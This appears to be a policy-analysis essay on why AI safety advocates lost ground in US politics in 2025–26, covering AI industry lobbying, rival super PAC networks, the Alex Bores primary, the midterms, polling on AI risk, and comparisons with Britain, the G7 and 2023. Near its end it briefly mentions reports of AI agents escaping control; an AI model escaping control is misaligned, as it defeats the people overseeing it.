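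The argument that the United States is in an AI race with China is a stronger rival explanation than DeepSeek because it was already common when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and people could make it without mentioning EA. It did not always work. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws less than six months after R1 came out, even though the moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would lose the race without it.

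## Industry lobbying and super PACs

AI companies and their investors put money into politics in three ways. They hired many more lobbyists from 2023. Some of their executives gave large sums to Trump's political funds around the time he returned to office. In August 2025, a group from the industry announced a network of super PACs devoted to AI, too late to explain the setbacks of that January or June.

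### Lobbying

Federal lobbyists must disclose whom they work for and which issues they lobby on. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) searched these disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centers. It was written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules.

| Year | Lobbyists who reported AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
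| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The table counts any lobbyist who mentioned one of these subjects at least once in a year, even if they spent most of their time on taxes or health care. Companies and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring in 2025, but they didn't all want fewer rules. Groups representing musicians and record companies wanted stronger copyright protection against AI developers. One of them, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

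Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, and nearly $300 million since the start of 2023, according to Bloomberg Government. These totals exclude what companies spend on their own lobbying staff. They also include some money for other issues, because firms don't have to divide a client's fee by subject.

Each company's lobbying total covers every issue it lobbies on, not just AI. In 2025, Meta spent $26.3 million and OpenAI about $3 million, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Anthropic spent $3.1 million, more than four times its 2024 total (Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*). In 2023 it had spent $210,000, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. So Anthropic, which favored stricter rules, slightly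 outspent OpenAI in 2025, but Meta spent more than eight times as much as either.

The growth in lobbying doesn't match the timing of the setbacks very well. The number of AI lobbyists rose by 66% in 2023, the year Biden signed his order, and by only 15% in 2025. Lobbying may have taken time to work, or it may have mattered mainly by stopping new laws. In September 2024, lawmakers and lobbyists already considered the industry's campaign a success because no bill regulating AI was moving in Congress, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. But lobbyists benefit from looking effective, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that most proposals for new policy fail anyway.

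Preempting state AI rules was a dominant subject of lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). The industry still lost the Senate vote on the moratorium that July, but it got some of what it wanted from Trump's December order. The day before he signed it, Trump held a televised meeting with technology executives and Bruce Mehlman, a lobbyist whose clients include Andreessen Horowitz (Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025)). The meeting shows that the industry had a kind of access to the president that AI safety advocates lacked, though it can't have prompted the order, because he had already announced that he would sign one.

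Lobbying may have had its clearest success on chip exports. Nvidia spent nearly $5 million on lobbying in 2025, almost eight times as much as the year before. That year the administration approved sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from the annual defense bill. Both decisions were losses for the many AI safety advocates who wanted tighter export controls. But Sacks had his own argument for selling the chips, and Nvidia may have been lobbying officials who already agreed with it.

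### From asking for rules to opposing them

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks" of powerful AI (O'Brien (2023), *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models. In May 2025, he called approval before release "disastrous" and doubted much milder measures too. Asked whether NIST should set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it," then added that it could be helpful (Lima-Strong (2025), *Transcript*). He had mentioned AI safety dozens of times in 2023, but there was a "notable absence" of it in 2025, according to Goldman (2025), *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*

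In its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI had already proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of licensing (Fortune, 2025).

The industry may have been following the politicians. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes." At the same hearing, Ted Cruz complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported Biden's kind of regulation, so at least one powerful Republican was pushing companies to oppose rules. If companies changed their position because Trump had won, their lobbying was partly an effect of the change in administration. But that can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 before the election.

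The OpenAI board crisis may also have contributed. The failed attempt to remove Altman left him with fewer internal critics, which would have affected OpenAI's politics regardless of effective altruism's reputation in Washington. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and Goldman reports that by the summer of 2024 about half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left the company. Some of those who left might have objected to lobbying against safety rules. Issue One dates OpenAI's first federal lobbyists to November 2023, the month of the crisis, but this is probably a coincidence, since ChatGPT's success had given the company plenty of reason to hire them.

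### Gifts to politicians

In October 2024 Altman gave the legal maximum of $3,300 each to Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, according to the Brennan Center. The following summer Cruz led the campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws, and Blackburn helped defeat it. A donation of this size probably gets the donor a meeting at most.

The gifts to Trump's funds were much larger. Altman gave $1 million to his inaugural fund. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave MAGA Inc. $25 million. Technology executives also donated millions towards Trump's rebuilding of the White House East Wing.

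Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) suggested that such gifts might achieve more than ordinary lobbying, because the White House was making most AI policy itself. That would help explain why AI safety advocates lost mainly to the executive branch. But the gifts can't explain the repeal of Biden's order, which Trump had promised well before any gift whose date is known. They could have influenced later decisions such as the December order, but Trump's advisers already wanted fewer rules, and it's hard to tell whether donors changed Trump's mind or rewarded him for agreeing with them.

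### Leading the Future and the fear of spending

The super PAC network Leading the Future was announced in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, the investor Ron Conway, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). It supports light regulation under a single federal law that overrides state laws. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

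The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August, after most of the year's setbacks had happened, so its spending can't have caused those. Only Trump's December order and the weakening of New York's RAISE Act came after the launch.

AI safety's successes may have helped create the super PAC network. Its backers announced it eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought it was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Without that support, he said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily."

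Politicians could still have feared such spending before anyone announced it, because they had just watched the cryptocurrency industry spend this way. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, opposing candidates who favored strict crypto rules and supporting friendly ones in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his seat that year, Fairshake said he was leaving "thanks to our efforts" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency (article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office). Leading the Future copied Fairshake's model, and its co-head, Josh Vlasto, is also Fairshake's spokesman.

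White argues that much of these groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If that fear had shaped AI policy by mid-2025, senators would probably have been reluctant to defy the industry on the moratorium, but 99 of them voted to strike it. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 about a month after Leading the Future launched.

New York is a better candidate for a case where super PAC money weakened a law. On November 16, 2025, Alex Bores, the Democratic assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, learned that Leading the Future had made him its first target and would spend millions against him. Three weeks later the figure was at least $10 million, according to his article in The Nation (Bores 2026, *Alex Bores*). That December, Governor Hochul pressed for a weaker version of the act. The campaign against Bores may have influenced her, but ordinary lobbying in Albany could have produced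 the same changes, and she did sign the law.

Fear of super PACs would have its largest effect on bills that legislators never introduce, which leave no record. One could test for it by checking whether state legislators who faced close elections abandoned more AI bills after August 2025 than those in safe seats.

Advocates of regulation soon had super PACs of their own. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and several allied super PACs. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors. In April, the only publicly known donor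 was Anthropic, which had given $20 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Anthropic later doubled that amount.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from going to elections, though its gifts may have freed other donors' money for that purpose. OpenAI also keeps its distance from Leading the Future. The Brockmans give to it in a "personal capacity," and the company says it is staying out of the midterms (Transformer, *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*).

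### Alex Bores's primary

Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, the only race in which the two networks fought each other at full strength. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other groups brought total spending for him to about $19 million. One of them, Dream NYC, got most of its money from two people who work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

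Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future's main target had lost, but the network didn't get a friendlier congressman. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on new data centers and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. In his victory speech he told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

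It isn't clear that the attacks cost Bores the seat. Lasher was the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which shares Bores's views on AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in that interpretation. But Leading the Future didn't publicly celebrate Bores's defeat, which would be odd if it thought it had caused it.

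Kovacevich thought super PACs like these were partly "sending a signal to other politicians." On that view, Leading the Future could have succeeded without changing any votes in Manhattan, as long as legislators elsewhere decided that writing an AI safety law wasn't worth the trouble. But the signal was mixed, because legislators who watched the race learned that the industry would spend $8 million against them and that the other side might spend twice as much to defend them.

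### The November results

Published totals for midterm spending differ because they include different groups. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) puts spending by AI super PACs at $72.3 million, using a tracker that Transformer built from federal filings up to November 6. Of this, $27.9 million came from groups friendly to the industry and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation. Molly White's tracker shows $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. White also gives a total of $250 million, which includes about $170 million from the crypto industry. All these totals cover only races for Congress. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins 2026) discusses the state spending they leave out.

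Announced sums are a poor guide to what a super PAC will spend on candidates. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but by Transformer's count, all the pro-industry AI groups combined spent less than a quarter of that on congressional races. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the elections. A politician who feared the group in late 2025 was reacting to a sum several times larger than the congressional spending that followed.

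The table shows how candidates backed by the two networks did in the general election races that Gage discusses by name. It leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future's candidates won.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | **Won:** Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | **Won:** Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) |
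| Republicans | **Lost:** Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) | **Won:** Pete Ricketts (Nebraska). **Lost:** Carlos De La Cruz (Texas), Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

Public First seems to have done better, but a candidate's party predicts the result much better than the source of the money does. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Moskowitz and Singer ran against each other, and the industry's candidate beat the one backed by AI safety money.

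Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. In that wave, most of the Democrats Public First backed might have won without its help, and the Republicans Leading the Future backed might have lost no matter how much it spent. The wave can't explain Ricketts's win, but Fairshake also spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, so we can't credit Public First with it. The wave also improved the records of two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which attacked candidates they saw as close to the AI industry. All 11 of their targets lost, but nearly all were Republicans. The wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat who was also one of their targets.

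AI industry money may even have become a burden. Two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham's Senate campaign, and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline." Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same day. The industry's strategists may have expected this. As of late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

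To separate the effect of the money from that of the electoral wave, researchers would have to compare each candidate who got AI money with similar candidates of the same party who didn't, and see which ones did better than their party usually does in their districts. Even a good estimate would cover only elections, and we still wouldn't know whether lobbyists and donors persuaded the officials who made policy in 2025.

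Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, had the most success of anyone that year, winning a seat in Congress. San Francisco would have elected a Democrat in any case, but the fight over SB 1047 evidently didn't end his career.

### Bankman-Fried in the ads

Leading the Future did use EA's worst scandal against Bores. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried had spent about $100,000 supporting Bores when he first ran for the state assembly in 2022. The network's first ad against Bores, in December 2025, linked him to Bankman-Fried and mentioned Bankman-Fried's conviction, according to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. In March, Think Big sent voters a mailer about the same money (MEXC's *Sam Bankman Fried’s past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*). Later ads brought up the support Bores had received from Bankman-Fried and other technology billionaires,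 and one asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" (News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026)).

The ads that reporters quoted named Bankman-Fried rather than effective altruism. This makes sense because few Americans can say what EA is, while about one in five told Rethink Priorities they had heard of him. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the EA Forum, mocked the network for also sending material that was harder to follow, with grievances from "tech Twitter" mailed to people who had never heard the word "doomer."

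The network also attacked Bores on an issue unrelated to Bankman-Fried. In its second ad, it accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology for immigration enforcement while he worked at Palantir, a data company. Bores's campaign called this "false and defamatory." By January, Think Big had spent $326,000 on that ad and nearly $120,000 on the first one, according to City & State (2026). In a Democratic primary, a connection to deportations was probably more damaging than a donation from four years earlier.

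Leading the Future, the super PAC network, opposed Bores because of the RAISE Act. Bankman-Fried gave it an argument to use with voters who might have liked the law. The network would still have attacked Bores if FTX had been an honest business, and it would still have had the Palantir ad. But few people in Manhattan would have heard about the 2022 donation without the network. Because the attack used both money and reputation, it makes little sense to divide the damage between them. We also don't know how much damage there was, since Bores's support rose while the ads were running.

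The Bores ads began too late to have contributed to most of the setbacks of 2025. The earlier attacks on EA that year needed much less money, since Sacks could reach his audience by posting on X and was already advising the president. Leading the Future's founding statement in August was vaguer, warning of a "vast force" trying to slow down AI (Fortune, 2025). By December the network had found a name that voters would recognize.

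## Public attention to AI risk

Voters mostly agreed with AI safety advocates before and during 2025. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% of respondents said the government had "not gone far enough" in regulating AI, while 21% said it had gone too far. The Fox News poll of December 2025 had similar results. Public opposition therefore can't explain the setbacks, though indifference might.

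### Support and salience

Pollsters measure support by describing a policy and asking people what they think of it. Most people answer, including many who had never considered the question. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or set priorities. A politician who defies the majority on a low-salience issue loses few votes, because most of that majority will choose between candidates on prices or immigration instead. The companies a rule would affect are much more likely to remember what the politician did. Newsom could veto SB 1047 at little risk with voters, even though most Californians favored it in one poll.

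Voters also disagreed about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, Balara reports, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Neither party stood to gain much from the issue. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

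Low salience can help advocates, because officials have more freedom to follow expert advice when few voters are paying attention to an issue. AI safety advocates benefited from this under Biden. But it also left them dependent on officials' goodwill, since few voters would punish officials for ignoring them. If they lost that goodwill because of EA's scandals, weak public attention would have made the loss more serious.

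### The issue-attention cycle

Public interest in a problem often fades without anyone being discredited. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events frighten the public, which also believes that society can solve the problem quickly.
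3. **Realizing the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from groups that benefit from the way things are.
4. **Gradual decline of interest.** People become discouraged, avoid the subject or get bored, and another problem takes its place.
5. **Post-problem.** Attention is low but occasionally returns, and the agencies and programs created earlier usually survive.

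AI risk seems to fit Downs's issue-attention cycle. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led to the alarm of 2023, when Biden signed his order and Britain held its summit. The fight over SB 1047 in 2024 made the drawbacks of regulation clearer, and we would expect interest to be falling by 2025. But it is easy to sort events into stages afterwards. Downs also expected only some problems to go through the cycle, mainly those that most people were not suffering from, whose causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and that had stopped being exciting. Catastrophic AI risk met the first two conditions in 2025, since the feared catastrophe had not happened and both AI companies and their users benefited from rapid progress. It is less clear that the subject had stopped being exciting.

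Downs relied on his own impressions, so *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on government agencies. Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorted them by policy area. These changes peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Where they could compare the decades before and after a peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. The government replaced the new organizations more often than it simply abolished them.

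The AI Safety Institute fits this pattern, since the Biden administration created it at the height of concern and the Trump administration renamed it instead of closing it. Fading attention could explain that even if EA's reputation had no effect. It explains the repeal of Biden's order less well, because Trump had promised the repeal in December 2023, before interest had much time to fade.

### Did attention fade?

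Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. It offers no list of answers, so respondents name AI only if they think of it themselves. Gallup has no separate category for AI, and the closest is "advancement of computers/technology." The table combines results from Gallup (2024), Gallup (2025) and Gallup (2026), extended to July 2026.

| Period | Share naming computers or technology |
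|---|---|
| December 2023 to June 2024 | 1% in March and April, nobody in June, under 0.5% in the other months |
| July 2024 to January 2025 | Nobody in August or September, under 0.5% in the other months |
| November 2025 to July 2026 | 1% in December and April, under 0.5% in the other months |

In August and September 2024, while California was deciding whether to enact SB 1047, nobody in Gallup's national samples gave technology as an answer. The table has no results for February to October 2025, but those before and after are similar. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected little change. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was 1.15%, and Gallup's December figure was 1%.

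These numbers are too close to zero to show a decline. They also miss some concern about AI, because Gallup may count a person who fears losing a job to a machine under unemployment. But they do show that AI was not a leading national concern in any of those months. By comparison, Gallup (2026) found that 28% named the government or poor leadership in July 2026, and 12% named immigration.

The most important result for explaining the setbacks is from December 2023, when under 0.5% of Americans named technology as the top problem, less than two months after Biden signed his executive order on AI. If salience was about as low when AI safety was winning as when it was losing, low salience can't by itself explain the change, though it can explain why the losses did politicians so little political harm.

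News coverage is a better measure of a rise and fall in attention, because journalists write about many subjects that few people would call the country's biggest problem. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found AI coverage had increased sharply. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared articles from before and after ChatGPT's release by counting groups of words associated with situations such as warning or danger. Warnings took up a much larger share of the later coverage, and journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" without specifying them.

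Much of that coverage may have had little to do with catastrophe. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish articles about AI by the kind of risk they discussed. After ChatGPT came out, articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks, including threats to humanity's existence, increased less. Most articles made no central argument about risk. Sweden may differ from the United States, but the result is a reason not to treat all news about AI as news about AI safety.

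Both of these comparisons date from 2024, so they can show the rise in coverage but not a decline in 2025. Records of internet searches for "AI risk" could cover the later years, but they don't distinguish worried voters from students researching an essay. The fall in attention that Downs's model predicts is plausible, but the evidence for 2025 is too limited to confirm it.

### What people worried about in 2026

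Concern about AI in general was high by 2026, and much of it was about money, work and local disruption. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change or running short of money.

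Data centers made some of this unease a local issue. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents would support a new data center in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bills. Higher electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29% of respondents, ahead of blackouts (24%) and job losses (21%). Weigel (2026), in *The year tech started losing*, wrote that the backlash had turned candidates of both parties into AI skeptics, who warned that the industry could take away communities' autonomy.

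Fear of catastrophe persisted. Forlini cites another Politico poll, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Without the same question from 2023 or 2025, we can't tell whether this fear had changed while other worries about AI increased.

The best-known polls of 2026 asked about different things, and only the last two in this table measured salience.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
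|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Pace of AI's progress | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
| YouGov, early May | Pace of AI's progress | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| AP-NORC, late September | Pace of AI's development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
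| Gallup, July | Most important national problem, in people's own words | Under 0.5% named computers or technology |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much AI and data centers mattered to people's votes | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

The first three results do not show a clear trend over the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) counted people who were not sure, which probably lowered its other figures. The May figure comes from YouGov (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the AP-NORC answers, which don't show why people disliked the pace. One man interviewed for the article, a Minnesota truck driver, was mainly afraid of self-driving trucks. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under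 human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers, and respondents did not have to choose between the two.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to the fears of AI safety advocates. A person can be "somewhat concerned" that something could "potentially" happen without thinking it likely, so the 38% who were very concerned are a better guide to strong feeling. Asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Quinnipiac also found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Because the question mentioned the possible delay, it is better evidence of support than a simple question about safety would be, but it doesn't measure how many people would vote on the issue.

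The NBC and Gallup figures could both be accurate, even though the NBC figure looks like a dramatic change. A voter may call AI and data centers a major factor when a pollster brings them up, and still name inflation when asked for the country's biggest problem. The NBC result, which Gage takes from a report in Politico, also combines AI with data centers, so someone who voted against a candidate over electricity bills would count the same as someone afraid of losing control of AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races.

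AI had become an issue that could matter in an election, a large change from 2024, but most people still put older issues first. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities that October. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had been the top issue for four years and had just become more important than ever.

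### Where attention fits among the causes

Good evidence that public attention to catastrophic risk fell before or during 2025 would not show why it fell. The public may have become bored, as Downs would predict. In that case, weak attention is a rival cause to reputational damage, and AI safety would have lost ground even without the fraud at FTX.

The scandals could also have reduced attention to AI risk. Editors may have stopped quoting people linked to EA, or readers may have stopped taking them seriously. The loss of attention would then be part of how the scandals caused the setbacks, rather than a rival explanation. FTX probably did not have this effect, since it collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out, and coverage of AI's dangers then increased. The OpenAI crisis is harder to rule out because it came at the end of 2023, just when interest might have begun to fall anyway.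 To test its effect, researchers could compare how often newspapers quoted EA-linked experts on AI risk with how often they quoted equally worried experts from outside the movement. If only the EA-linked experts lost coverage after November 2023, boredom with the subject would be a poor explanation.

Officials can also affect public attention. The political scientist Danny Hayes explains in *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) that reporters move on from a dramatic event unless new ones keep drawing them back, and that they struggle to write stories about consensus. A White House that stops holding events about AI risk gives them less to report. Attention would then have fallen because the administration changed, and treating the drop in attention and the change of administration as separate causes would count the same influence twice.

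Officials may also change what their supporters think. Around the start of June 2026, YouGov found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, after Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, AP-NORC's figures were 54% for Republicans and 76% for Democrats. Some Republicans may have followed the president, although the pollsters' different methods could also explain the difference.

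Events in 2026 are some evidence against the idea that EA's bad name kept the public from worrying about AI. That September, while officials attacked the movement by name, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei warned loudly about AI, and Forlini wrote that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the attacks began. Few Americans knew what EA was, so few could have connected it with their own worries. Rising electricity bills and reports of AI agents escaping control gave people reasons to worry that didn't depend on trusting the movement.

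## Comparisons across time, countries and states

Most of the possible causes of the 2025 setbacks changed in Washington within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate there. Other times and places, where some of these causes were weaker or missing, can help. All the comparisons are rough, since several things differ at once in each, but they can still count against the strongest versions of an explanation.

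### 2023: gains after the FTX collapse

From November 2022 to November 2023, Biden was president, Rishi Sunak's Conservatives governed Britain, and AI companies had the same interest in avoiding costly rules as in 2025. EA's reputation had already fallen after FTX collapsed. If politicians held FTX's fraud against AI safety advocates, 2023 should have been a bad year for those advocates.

AI safety advocates had their best year up to then in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how quickly the British government's position changed. In March, four months after FTX failed, Sunak's government wrote that it would be "premature" to regulate the large models behind products like ChatGPT. It then announced £100 million for a taskforce whose main purpose was to help Britain build and use AI. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak,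 discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

Sunak announced the summit in June. He also refocused the taskforce on safety and put the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth in charge of it. Hogarth had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By early November, 29 signatories, including the United States and China, had endorsed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and the taskforce had become the world's first AI safety institute. Biden signed his executive order the same week.

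The attention ChatGPT brought to AI could have hidden a good deal of reputational damage, which makes this evidence less decisive. Without the FTX fraud, advocates might have won binding rules in 2023 instead of summits and voluntary tests. But Britain's record gives little support to that idea. Sunak said shortly before the summit that the answer was "not to rush to regulate," and British governments had preferred light rules for AI since well before FTX collapsed.

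It probably also mattered who gave the warnings. Sunak heard them from the heads of AI companies, and the public heard them from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. A politician who wanted to avoid EA could still listen to these people. By 2025 advocates had lost one of their most useful messengers because Altman had turned against licensing, a change that may have had nothing to do with EA's reputation.

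A defender of the reputational explanation can reply that a scandal may do little harm for years, until an opponent uses it. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, writes that EA briefly faded into the background after FTX collapsed, then came back into the news when the Trump administration attacked it. Leading the Future likewise used Bankman-Fried's old donation in its ads against Alex Bores. This reply is plausible, but if the delay can be any length, the timing of a setback can never count against the explanation. And if the stigma does nothing until an opponent uses it, much of the cause lies in whatever gave the opponent a motive.

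Another reply is that the damage needed the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023, which made EA look like a threat to a successful company. This version is easier to test because it predicts a turn soon afterwards. Outside the United States, none came for at least eight months:

- In February 2024, the British government accepted that governments would in time want binding requirements on the most capable models, which was further than it had gone before.
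- In March, the European Union passed its AI Act, which includes rules for general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risk."
- In May, at a summit in Seoul, companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI promised to write safety frameworks for their most advanced models.
- In July, the Labour Party won the British election after promising "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop such models.

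The first major American defeat, Newsom's veto of SB 1047, came ten months after the crisis. OpenAI and many of its investors are Californian, so the crisis may have done more harm in California than in London or Seoul. The dates are evidence against an effect that was both quick and felt everywhere, but not against one that was slow or local.

### Other countries in 2025

Nearly all the politicians who attacked EA by name in 2024 and 2025 were American. If EA's reputation was a major cause of the setbacks, AI safety should have kept its standing better in other countries, where politicians had less reason to think about EA. This comparison holds the year and the state of the technology roughly fixed, while EA's political importance varies. France, Canada and Japan are better tests than Britain, because EA started at Oxford.

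AI safety lost standing in many of these countries too. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the change through statements by the G7, a group of seven large democracies. In 2023 the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, with guidance on testing models for biological threats and self-replication. In 2024 its leaders invited Pope Francis, who called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. At their 2025 summit in Canada, they issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* that does not contain the word "safety." It focused mainly on strain on power grids and the risk that people would be left out of the AI boom.

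Counting words in a summit statement measures tone, and each year's host has a large say in the agenda. But Kraus finds the same shift in more substantive decisions. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. NATO planned to bring new technologies into use within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some risk in doing so.

The Paris summit of February 2025 also moved away from the safety agenda of Bletchley Park and Seoul. France called it the AI Action Summit, and much of the news from it concerned investment. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance had come to Paris to complain about excessive regulation, whereas the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security, an objection that an AI safety advocate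 could have made.

Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute. Kraus points out that the institute broke a 2023 promise to study bias by dropping the subject. But it kept studying the severe risks that EA's followers worry about most, which would be odd if EA's bad reputation had caused the change.

Pressure from the United States is one obvious common cause. Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and his administration lobbied against implementing the EU's AI Act. Kraus suggests that leaders who wanted to calm tensions over trade and defense may have avoided adding a quarrel over AI. If so, the other countries are not independent cases. Whatever caused the change in Washington would also have affected them through diplomacy, including reputational damage if it was part of the cause.

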